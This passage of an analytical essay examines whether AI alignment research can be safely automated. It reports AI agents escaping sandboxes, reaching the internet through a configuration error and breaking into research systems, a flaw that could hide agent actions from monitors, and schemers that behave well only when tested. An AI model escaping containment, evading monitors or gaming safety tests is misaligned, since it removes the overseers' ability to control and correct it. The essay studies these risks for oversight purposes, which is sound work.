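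Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Some of the study's leaders disclose that they are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. The agents had to submit a paper and couldn't report that they had found no answer, which may have pushed the second agent towards its sweeping negative claim. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated that agent's project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, the new agent made similar mistakes, although it did find real data to work with. Stronger models may do better, and the team plans to test some. The case still shows that an agent can report its work honestly and reason poorly.

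### How a safety assessment can mislead without sabotage

The original authors easily found the faults in these papers. Bowkis and colleagues worry about research whose faults nobody finds, so that everyone wrongly believes the programme has found a way to align the next agent. They leave aside agents that sabotage the work and programmes that are known to have failed.

The argument starts from the overall safety assessment of the next agent. This assessment has to show a low risk of scheming and also be calibrated, so that among many agents given a 1% chance of scheming, about one in a hundred is a schemer.

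Nobody can measure this directly, because that would mean putting an agent where it could do serious harm and watching what it did. Researchers instead use proxies, such as honesty tests, probes of a model's internal activations, and experiments on models deliberately trained to misbehave. Somebody must then judge how much the results imply about the real agent. Bowkis and colleagues count making this judgement, combining the evidence, and deciding which research to pursue among the fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise because human judgement of them is flawed.

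An agent that learns from flawed human judgement will tend to reproduce the flaws, and human reviewers will tend to miss them. Such errors can be hard to spot even in work that looks precise. Automated red teaming, for example, searches for bad behaviour and may produce a simple count of failures. But the agent has to choose which behaviours to look for, build the test environment and interpret each transcript, and all of these choices affect what the count means. If agents later invent the measures too, a fault in one measure will affect every study that uses it as a target.

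Human researchers have always made errors of judgement. Physicists in the nineteenth century widely believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether, and they gave up the idea only after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's 1905 theory of special relativity. Bowkis and colleagues credit such corrections to iteration, in which later work exposes earlier mistakes. Alignment research can't depend on iteration when a developer is deciding whether to release an agent, because an overoptimistic assessment may lead the developer to release a dangerous agent before anyone discovers the error.

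They also expect errors by AI systems to be harder to find than human ones, for five reasons. Training rewards work that human judges approve of, so the errors that remain are the ones judges don't notice. Agents may make mistakes that a human wouldn't, such as naming a file `scheming_test.py` and so revealing the purpose of the test to the model being tested. Agents share weights and training data, so their work is more correlated than human researchers' work. They also produce more of it, which leaves more room for hidden connections between studies. Finally, the alignment of a superintelligence may depend on arguments that no human can follow.

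Of these reasons, the point about training is the most persuasive, because it assumes only that judges have blind spots. The worry about alien mistakes has less support so far, since the two rejected papers failed because they used convenient data and overgeneralised, which are familiar human faults. Bowkis and colleagues also accept that many current errors are relatively easy to catch. The point about arguments beyond human understanding concerns future systems, and nobody can test it yet.

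### Ten results that share one assumption

A safety assessment can be badly wrong even if every paper it relies on is right within its stated uncertainty. Bowkis and colleagues describe ten papers that all give evidence that the next agent is safe and all depend on the same theory of how agents behave. Their example has no numbers, but an invented case shows how large the error can be.

Suppose researchers start with a 20% probability that an agent is scheming, which is odds of 1 to 4. Each of ten studies uses a test that a non-scheming agent passes 80% of the time and a schemer 40% of the time, so each pass halves the odds. The agent passes all ten. If the results are independent, the odds become

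$$\frac{1}{4}\times\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{10}\approx 0.00024$$

or a probability of about 0.02%. A developer might well release the agent on that basis.

But all ten studies assume that the agent can't distinguish a test from real use. Suppose there is a 10% chance that this is false, and that a schemer would then behave itself during tests and pass as often as any other agent. The correct odds are

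$$\frac{1}{4}\times\left[0.9\times\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{10}+0.1\right]\approx 0.025$$

which is a probability of 2.5%, a hundred times higher.

| How the assessor treats the shared assumption | Probability of scheming |
|---|---|
| Ignores the chance that it is false | 0.02% |
| Allows for that chance in each study, but treats the studies as independent | 0.06% |
| Recognises that it holds or fails for all ten together | 2.5% |
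| Learns that it is false | 20% |

In the second row, every paper discloses its uncertainty correctly, but the total is still nearly 40 times too low. A reviewer who checks the papers one at a time is unlikely to notice the error, because allowing for the assumption changes the probability for a single study only from 11% to 12%.

More research of the same kind doesn't help much either. Ninety more passes would lower the probability from 2.46% to 2.44%, while one pass on an equally strong test that works even if the agent knows it is being tested would halve it to about 1.2%. An automated programme can easily produce the ninety studies, and they would make the evidence look much more impressive.

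Real dependencies are harder to identify than this one. They can come from the agents, from human reviewers' shared biases, or from shared methods. Some involve groups of studies rather than pairs. Suppose three studies are each wrong half the time, and the third is wrong exactly when the first two are both right or both wrong. Any two of them look independent, but all three are wrong a quarter of the time instead of an eighth. Dependencies can also appear suddenly. If a new agent learns to manipulate its own training, every paper that assumed this was impossible fails at once.

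An assessor could keep the dependencies manageable by relying on a few key papers, but would then have to trust whoever selected them. Bowkis and colleagues also point to safety engineering, where analysts draw networks showing how pieces of evidence depend on one another. In the invented case, such a network would correct the total if somebody thought to include the shared assumption.

### Carlsmith's case for starting with what people can check

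The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), although he too thinks failure is quite plausible. Bowkis and colleagues drew partly on his essay for their sketch of an automated programme, so the two works discuss much the same plan. Carlsmith's goal is an AI system that safely does alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. People would therefore need to evaluate work at roughly that level, which is easier than evaluating the work of a superintelligence.

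He distinguishes evaluating an output from evaluating the process that produced it. Someone unsure about a string theory textbook can check its claims or ask who wrote and reviewed it. Most judgements combine the two. A detective may believe a detailed, consistent alibi partly because an ordinary suspect would struggle to invent one. The same alibi from a superintelligence would be much weaker evidence.

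People could get evidence about the process AI systems use to do research by studying how the systems' behaviour generalises. For example, they might train a system on the easiest physics problems, then test it on harder ones whose answers they can still check. The result would be evidence about how it does on a third level, where they can't check the answers. Tools that reveal a model's reasoning or motives would provide further evidence. Both sources fail if the system deliberately manipulates the evidence, so Carlsmith gives high priority to detecting schemers. If a system might be scheming, people would have to rely mainly on checking its outputs.

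How well people can check an agent's conclusions depends on the kind of research. In "number-go-up" work, they only need to see whether a score improved. In what Carlsmith calls normal science, they can test a claim by experiment or check the mathematics. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, they can only think about the argument and debate it, and he considers humanity's record there fairly weak. These categories depend on how people check the work, so relativity counts as normal science because physicists could test its predictions, even though it was a great conceptual breakthrough.

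Carlsmith considers much of alignment research to be normal science, with some advantages over biology. Researchers can inspect and alter a model almost at will, and their experiments run at computer speed. He proposes automating this kind of research first and using it to improve how the rest is evaluated.

Researchers could measure which methods of evaluation work, even on conceptual subjects, by testing them on questions whose answers they already know. For example, they could keep recent string theory results out of an AI system's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields can reach those results with its help. They could also plant subtle errors in philosophical arguments and test whether AI assistance helps people find errors they had missed.

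### Where the two positions part

Both works accept that agents can produce misleading research without trying to deceive anyone, that people are poor judges of some alignment questions, and that there may be no second chance after a wrong safety assessment. They also recommend similar experiments. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing oversight methods on tasks that experts can judge but non-experts can't, and using the experts' answers to check whether a method helps the non-experts.

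Carlsmith disagrees with Bowkis and colleagues about how much of the work people can check. Carlsmith acknowledges that somebody has to interpret an alignment experiment, but thinks this is about as hard as interpreting one in biology. Bowkis and colleagues think the hard part is getting from the experiment to a conclusion about alignment. Each seems right about a different claim. Normal science can test whether a training method reduces sycophancy in a given model, but whether the method will keep a much more capable successor honest depends on a judgement that the same experiment can't settle.

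Carlsmith takes comfort in the progress of the empirical sciences, while Bowkis and colleagues attribute much of that progress to repeated correction. Individual expert verdicts are unreliable. NeurIPS has twice had two separate committees review the same set of papers, and Kirgis and colleagues report that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of decisions. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the review had been rerun. Repeated experiments can overcome much of this noise, but a decision to deploy may have to rest on a single round of judgement.

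The main disagreement is over whether success on problems with known answers predicts success on problems without them. Carlsmith expects to learn a great deal from experiments on this question if scheming can be ruled out. Bowkis and colleagues reply that nobody can measure how well success carries over from tasks people can check to tasks they can't. Dividing a hard judgement into easier ones may help, but some of the parts will still need judgement, and there is no good existing method for recombining parts whose uncertainties are correlated.

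The results from the rejected papers are inconclusive. The AI referee identified many of the right flaws, which supports Carlsmith's hope that AI systems can help people evaluate research. But it saw only bad papers, so it might reject good ones too. Carlsmith's order of work looks sensible for the near future. Its weakest point is combining evidence, which he treats as part of writing a safety case without saying how to do it. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing agents on sets of correlated events, and Carlsmith's programme could easily include that.

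### Which errors each limit reduces

Short tasks would probably have helped the two agents that settled too early. If an agent had returned to a researcher after its first small experiment, she could have asked for a proper test before it dropped the idea. But with short tasks, she has to combine the results herself. If she divides the ten invented studies into a hundred tasks, every task still depends on the assumption that the agent can't recognise a test, and that assumption is now harder for her to notice.

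Supervising an agent's steps is better suited to catching faults of method. A reviewer who saw the agent choose to count words could have objected before it built a paper on that measure. But training on approved steps, like training on approved papers, favours whatever looks right to the overseer. MONA has the same weakness. Feedback on steps also helps little if the agent responds to every objection by adding another caveat.

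A sandbox does the least to make conclusions sound. It can protect a score from agents that try to game it by keeping the test questions out of their reach, but neither of the rejected papers had that problem. A sandbox also contains only the data people put in it, so a method that works inside it may not work as well elsewhere, much as the agent's detector did worse on real changes than on artificial ones. When the researchers and the monitor are the same model, as in Anthropic's August study, the monitor may miss the same errors that the researchers miss.

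Approval is most useful at a few decisive points, such as when an agent wants to abandon a hypothesis, choose its data or generalise from its results. An expert asked to approve the claim that no internal signal could work would have seen that the evidence covered only a few signals. But the approver has to know the subject well, and the reviewers in this experiment had spent months on the question. An approver who checks one paper at a time also can't detect an assumption that all the papers share. In the invented case, an approver could be right about all ten papers and still accept a total that is far too low.

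A more useful rule would require each study to list its main assumptions, and have someone compare the lists before combining the results. This would take little effort, but it would catch only the assumptions that somebody had recognised, which may not include the most dangerous ones.

### Matching designs to tasks

An agent can safely have more freedom when people can independently check its conclusions. The following matches apply that principle to alignment research tasks, assuming a sandbox or other control already limits the damage the agent could do.

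| Task | How people can check it | Suitable design | Error most likely to remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running an existing benchmark | Run it again | Short-horizon assistant | The benchmark measures the wrong thing |
| Improving a benchmark score | Use hidden tests from different sources | Sandboxed agent | The gain disappears in real use |
| Proving a theorem about a training method | Use a proof checker | Sandboxed agent | The theorem doesn't describe the real system |
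| Explaining why a model misbehaves | Test new predictions and replicate | Agent with approval at decisive points | The agent dropped a better explanation |
| Designing a test for scheming | Try it on models with known hidden faults | Step-supervised tool, with an expert reviewing the design | Real schemers differ from the examples |
| Choosing which research to fund | Compare forecasts with later results | Person, with forecasts from a predictor | Everyone favours the same approach |
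| Judging a safety case | Argue about it and look for shared assumptions | Person, with short-horizon assistants | People and assistants share a blind spot |

The same work can belong in more than one row of the table. A proof checker can confirm that a theorem about "agency" follows from its definitions, but deciding whether those definitions capture agency is conceptual research. In the sycophancy project, a sandboxed agent is suited to raising the score, but the claim that the model will be candid after release belongs much closer to the bottom. A laboratory that lets one agent both raise the score and make that claim is in effect letting it choose how people will check its work.

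If the agent might be scheming, the boundary moves up, because people can use the agent only where their checks would catch deliberate sabotage. That is a higher standard than catching honest mistakes. Carlsmith is more optimistic about meeting it for experiments and proofs than for conceptual arguments. The first three rows come closest to meeting the standard, but even there an agent could hold back good work it was able to do.

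For safety cases, assistants can still save time on the parts with clear answers, such as tracing a number to its experiment or finding every study that uses a particular method. Bowkis and colleagues also propose having one agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies, and a second agent try to predict the conclusions of the whole body from those alone. If the second agent succeeded, people would have far less to read and fewer dependencies to work out. The new studies could still rest on an assumption that all of the old ones share.

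Laboratories could also test the people who judge the case. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having one team prompt an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers while another team searches for them with AI help. The errors the second team missed would show which kinds of mistake get past review, at least among those the first team thought to plant.

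## Do limits on autonomy last as agents improve?

Matching each task to a suitable design helps only if laboratories keep to the match once a faster option exists. The essayist Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), gave the best-known argument that they won't. A "tool AI" supplies information for people to act on, while an "agent AI" acts by itself. Gwern expects agents to displace tools because people get more use out of them and because systems that can act also learn better. (The title is a joke about competitive pressure, and the argument doesn't need a tool to want anything.)

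### The case that agents win

Gwern's economic argument uses Amdahl's law, a rule about how much anyone can gain by speeding up one part of a process. Take a trading program whose human overseer causes half of the delay in each decision. Better software can at most double the program's speed while she stays, and a rival without an overseer has no such ceiling. In general, if the overseer accounts for a fraction $f$ of the time each step takes, removing her multiplies the speed by

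$$\frac{1}{1-f}$$

In research, $f$ depends on how long the agent works between reviews. If each review takes ten minutes, the gain from dropping reviews would be as follows.

| Agent's work per step | Reviewer's share of the time | Speed without the review |
|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 2% | 1.02 times |
| 30 minutes | 25% | 1.33 times |
| 3 minutes | 77% | 4.3 times |

The reviewer works equally fast in every row, but waiting for her review holds the agent back more as it gets faster. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that this happened at Anthropic, where human code review became the bottleneck as Claude wrote more of the code.

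Gwern also expects people to contribute less as the systems improve. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of chess programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked among the program's suggestions, and from about 2007 human mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick, decided more and more games. Because a chess game has a winner, players could discover that their own choices were losing games, but a laboratory that stops reviewing its agents' safety research may see output rise and never learn what mistakes reviewers would have caught.

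The learning argument is that a system learns more from data it chooses itself. Suppose that, in the sycophancy project, training on too high a percentage of conversations in which the user is wrong makes the model reject users who are right, and someone wants to find that limit to within one percentage point. A plan fixed in advance needs 99 training runs, one for each percentage from 1 to 99. An agent that uses each result to choose the next run can halve the remaining range every time, so it needs seven. This assumes a sharp limit and tests without noise. Gwern gives AlphaGo as a real example. It first learned to predict moves in human games, then reached superhuman strength by playing against itself, which let it explore positions that the human games didn't contain.

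Agents also can't do worse than tools if they have enough data to learn when acting doesn't help, a condition Gwern points out. The proof is short, since an agent can always choose not to act and then do whatever a tool would have done. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 hadn't learned when not to act.

### Three replies

Bounded systems may supply most of the value. Gwern notes that Drexler, who proposed bounded AI services, expects narrow systems to win economically despite the benefits of agency. The learning argument is strong against pure predictors but much weaker against the designs in between, because many of Gwern's examples are choices inside a computation or during training, such as which part of an image to examine or which examples to learn from. A system can make those choices without access to the outside world. A person could also approve each of the seven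 runs in the example, which would take 70 minutes and still save 92 runs.

Failures also make autonomy expensive. At the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid researchers, a ten-minute review costs $25, so on cost alone a company should skip the review if it prevents less than $25 of harm per step on average. Preventing a $10 million accident that has a one-in-a-million chance of happening saves an average of $10, which is too little to justify the review, but at a one-in-100,000 chance the average rises to $100, which is enough. More capable agents may make fewer mistakes but do more damage with each, so it's unclear whether review will become more or less worthwhile as they improve.

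If an accident harms an outside company that never recovers its losses, the laboratory can also leave most of the damage out of its calculation. Liability law would make the laboratory count that damage. Gwern accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow or even stop the adoption of agents, "but the pressure will always be there".

The third reply is that developers can agree on limits, so that nobody loses business by being careful. According to The Next Web, Anthropic argues that a laboratory pausing alone would only change who leads. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called in September for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. Clark describes a statement in which about 1,337 employees, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, ask the US government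 to support tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". But such an agreement is hard to reach. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that President Trump rejected the idea of new rules in September.

### How much of Anthropic's research Claude leads

Anthropic's own figures suggest that the pressure is strong. In August 2026, Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Anthropic says AI "leads" when it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. This is AL4 on a scale from the research group Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). More than 90% of the work had reached at least AL3, where AI does large portions of a task under close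 human direction, but none had reached AL5.

*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July, and sorted them into 542 categories of varying detail. Claude studied how staff carried out the tasks and how much AI took part, and a separate Claude model then assigned the levels of AI involvement.

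Anthropic's models were therefore rating their own contribution. If they overrated it, the 26% is too high, but the February figure is probably too high as well if Anthropic rated that month's work in the same way. The index also counts tasks by level, so a modest improvement could produce a large jump if it moved many tasks from just below AL4 to just above it.

According to Tom's Hardware, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called an earlier Anthropic report on the subject a "bait and switch" because it showed faster coding under human direction, not a system improving itself. The index is compatible with his view, since a person still supervises work at AL4.

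People can't approve every step when so many agents are working. About 30,000 agents were at work at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August, and the company analysed more than a billion of their decisions that month. Reviewing each one for ten seconds would have taken about 17,000 people working full-time for the month. Anthropic instead uses monitoring software to do nearly all of the approving. One monitor checks every action before the agent carries it out, and it blocked about one in 47,000. Another examines finished work and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review, and about 50 of those reach a person.

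### OpenAI's research intern

In September, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses the term for a system that can do clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

People at OpenAI still set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. Very little of the text its agents produced was high-level planning. Over six months, people also intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. An automated classifier judged which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI left out those with uncertain outcomes.

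By mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of model output a day at public prices. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the 3.1 figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. OpenAI expects research as a whole to speed up less than these numbers suggest.

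The two companies' figures support part of Gwern's prediction. People gave agents longer tasks and directed them less closely, a change that took only six months at Anthropic. People still chose the questions and decided whether to deploy. They may have kept these decisions only because agents are still bad at them, as the two papers that Kirgis and colleagues' reviewers rejected suggest. If so, the limit will disappear as agents improve. Until agents can make these decisions well, nobody can tell whether companies would choose to keep them for people.

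### What companies withdrew, paused and resumed

Both companies also took some autonomy away in 2026. The main cases stood as follows in early December.

| What stopped | When | Condition for resuming | Position in early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use of OpenAI's long-horizon model | Before July 20 | New tests and a monitor that can pause a session | OpenAI had restored limited access by July |
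| Reinforcement learning on OpenAI's latest models intended for deployment | Two weeks in the summer | Stronger research environments and wider monitoring | The pause was over |
| Reinforcement learning and internal use of OpenAI's frontier models | September 20 to October 1 | Attack tests, repairs and no live internet in training | Training and internal use had resumed |
| Pretraining of Anthropic's next flagship model | From November | Enough progress on security to satisfy the company | On hold until at least January |

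OpenAI's long-horizon model, which could work alone for very long periods, behaved in unwanted ways that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI withdrew the model and turned the failures into new tests. It also trained the model to remember its instructions better, gave users a clearer view of its work and added a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions. When the monitor pauses a session, the user decides whether to continue. OpenAI then replayed a small set of the earlier cases with the new safeguards and judged everything the safeguards missed to be of low severity.

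OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports no serious circumvention in the several weeks after the model's return. OpenAI doesn't give the number of sessions, which determines how reassuring this result is. If $n$ independent sessions pass without a serious breach, the true rate is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence, so even 300 clean sessions would be compatible with a rate of nearly 1%. On July 20, the day it published this account, OpenAI shut down the service that ran its training environments because agents had broken into its research systems.

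September's pause was broader because it also covered internal use. It began after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. Before ending it, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its restricted environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's findings that the agents escaped sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws, tightened its networks and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems, then resumed on October 1.

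In a pilot review, METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes by late October.

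IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* summarises the rules that OpenAI set out in November and now applies. Frontier training has no live internet connection, and staff must produce evidence of aligned behaviour throughout. A shutdown system can stop further model output in research work within 35 seconds of an order. Once a model enters internal use, however, employees can give it wider access to the internet, Slack, code and company infrastructure, and OpenAI relies more on the model's alignment, system-level protections and live monitoring. A research assistant works at this later stage, so the internet ban that applied during its training can end when it begins to help with research.

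Anthropic's delay is unusual because, according to its chief executive, Dario Amodei, no safety incident caused it. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that he wanted stronger safeguards and better alignment before pretraining, the long first stage that gives a model its basic abilities. Smaller research projects continue, and he acknowledges that they will make up for some of the delay.

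Neither company had announced a general halt. OpenAI postponed GPT-6.1 Astra for safety reasons but released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that employees told Axios the companies were debating whether to keep some future models inside the laboratory or stop training even more advanced ones. Keeping a model inside would protect the public from some misuse, but it would do little to restrict research agents, which already work inside the laboratory.

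Some limits seem to last better than others as agents improve. Human approval takes more of people's time with every step an agent takes, so it becomes harder to keep as agents get faster. Blocking internet access is inconvenient and cuts agents off from useful information, but it doesn't take extra human time for each experiment. In 2026, companies mostly loosened approval requirements and tightened restrictions on access.

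### Would the time saved go to alignment?

Faster research helps alignment only if companies use some of the gain for it. In a sample week in July, safety work used about 6% of the computing power Anthropic spent on AI research and development, and about 12% of the computing power spent on AI-driven research. If researchers divided their saved time in the same proportions, safety would get 6% to 12% of it. The true share of people's time may well be higher because, as 凤凰网 notes, safety research usually needs much less computing power than training a frontier model.

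Which research agents speed up matters, as well as the share of the work they do. If agents double the speed of both safety and capability research, safety work gets done sooner but doesn't advance relative to capabilities. It could even fall behind, because capability research has many scores for an agent to improve, while some of the most important alignment questions have none.

When a limit doesn't direct the resources it frees to a particular use, they can move to other work, as happened under OpenAI's summer restrictions. On August 7, the company moved work on Astra, then unreleased, to more secure environments. Over the following week, computing for Astra-class models fell by another 59.2%, but computing for other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall. These percentages imply that Astra-class work had used about a quarter of the total beforehand, and that the total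 fell by only about 2%. OpenAI expects computing to shift to other uses whenever it introduces new controls. During the earlier restrictions, by contrast, most of the computing in Astra-class experiments went to testing safety and security improvements.

A limit can also direct resources to safety work. Under a rule Amodei announced in November, Anthropic won't use a new model for capabilities research for the first 14 days after training, but will allow safety and security work. If a new model finished training every 60 days, safety researchers would have the newest one to themselves for nearly a quarter of the time. The rule covers only the new model, so capabilities researchers could keep using the previous one, much as OpenAI's staff moved to models other than Astra. Amodei has also proposed a legal waiting period of about 60 to 90 days before a company can use a much stronger model to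 improve its successors, with narrow exceptions for safety.

Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety and related work, and more than 100 others are following. This is probably better evidence of its priorities than the shares of computing power, although some of the work is protecting its systems from theft and attack, which isn't alignment research. The policy organisation IFP proposes making such moves conditional. If automated research passed a threshold for severe risk, incentives would shift resources towards making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. Spreading the benefits would slow the riskiest work but wouldn't produce any alignment research.

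### Signs that a limit is holding

A company that never loosened its limits would have little use for better agents, so loosening them isn't in itself a sign of failure. But the company should have said beforehand what evidence would justify it. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) notes that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon all have safety policies that cover the risk of AI improving itself. Such policies also need thresholds precise enough for an outsider to tell when a company has crossed them.

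OpenAI has proposed a series of capability levels, in which a company must show it can handle the risks of the next level before moving up. The first test would be whether people can see and understand what a model is doing. OpenAI would measure capability by perplexity, which reflects how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text. Pachocki concedes that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, so the figures are hard to compare. The proposal also doesn't explain what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

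Outside checks are most useful when the reviewers can disagree with the company. METR (2026) reviewed the automated research part of Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. According to METR, a staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, and the argument didn't account for how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it.

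Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its own employees. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match this, and in November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's promise. Apollo, for example, will have six people at OpenAI for four months to examine whether training encouraged models to work covertly against their developers and whether monitoring would reveal it. OpenAI can ask them to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. They can publish what employees tell them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they establish it independently, though they can disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

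The remaining evidence comes from cases where a company tightened a limit to its own disadvantage. OpenAI's pauses qualify, but each followed a failure that would have been hard to ignore. Anthropic's delay is stronger evidence if Amodei's account is right, because no incident forced the company to act. If pretraining begins in January, outsiders can judge that decision only if Anthropic publishes the evidence that convinced it.
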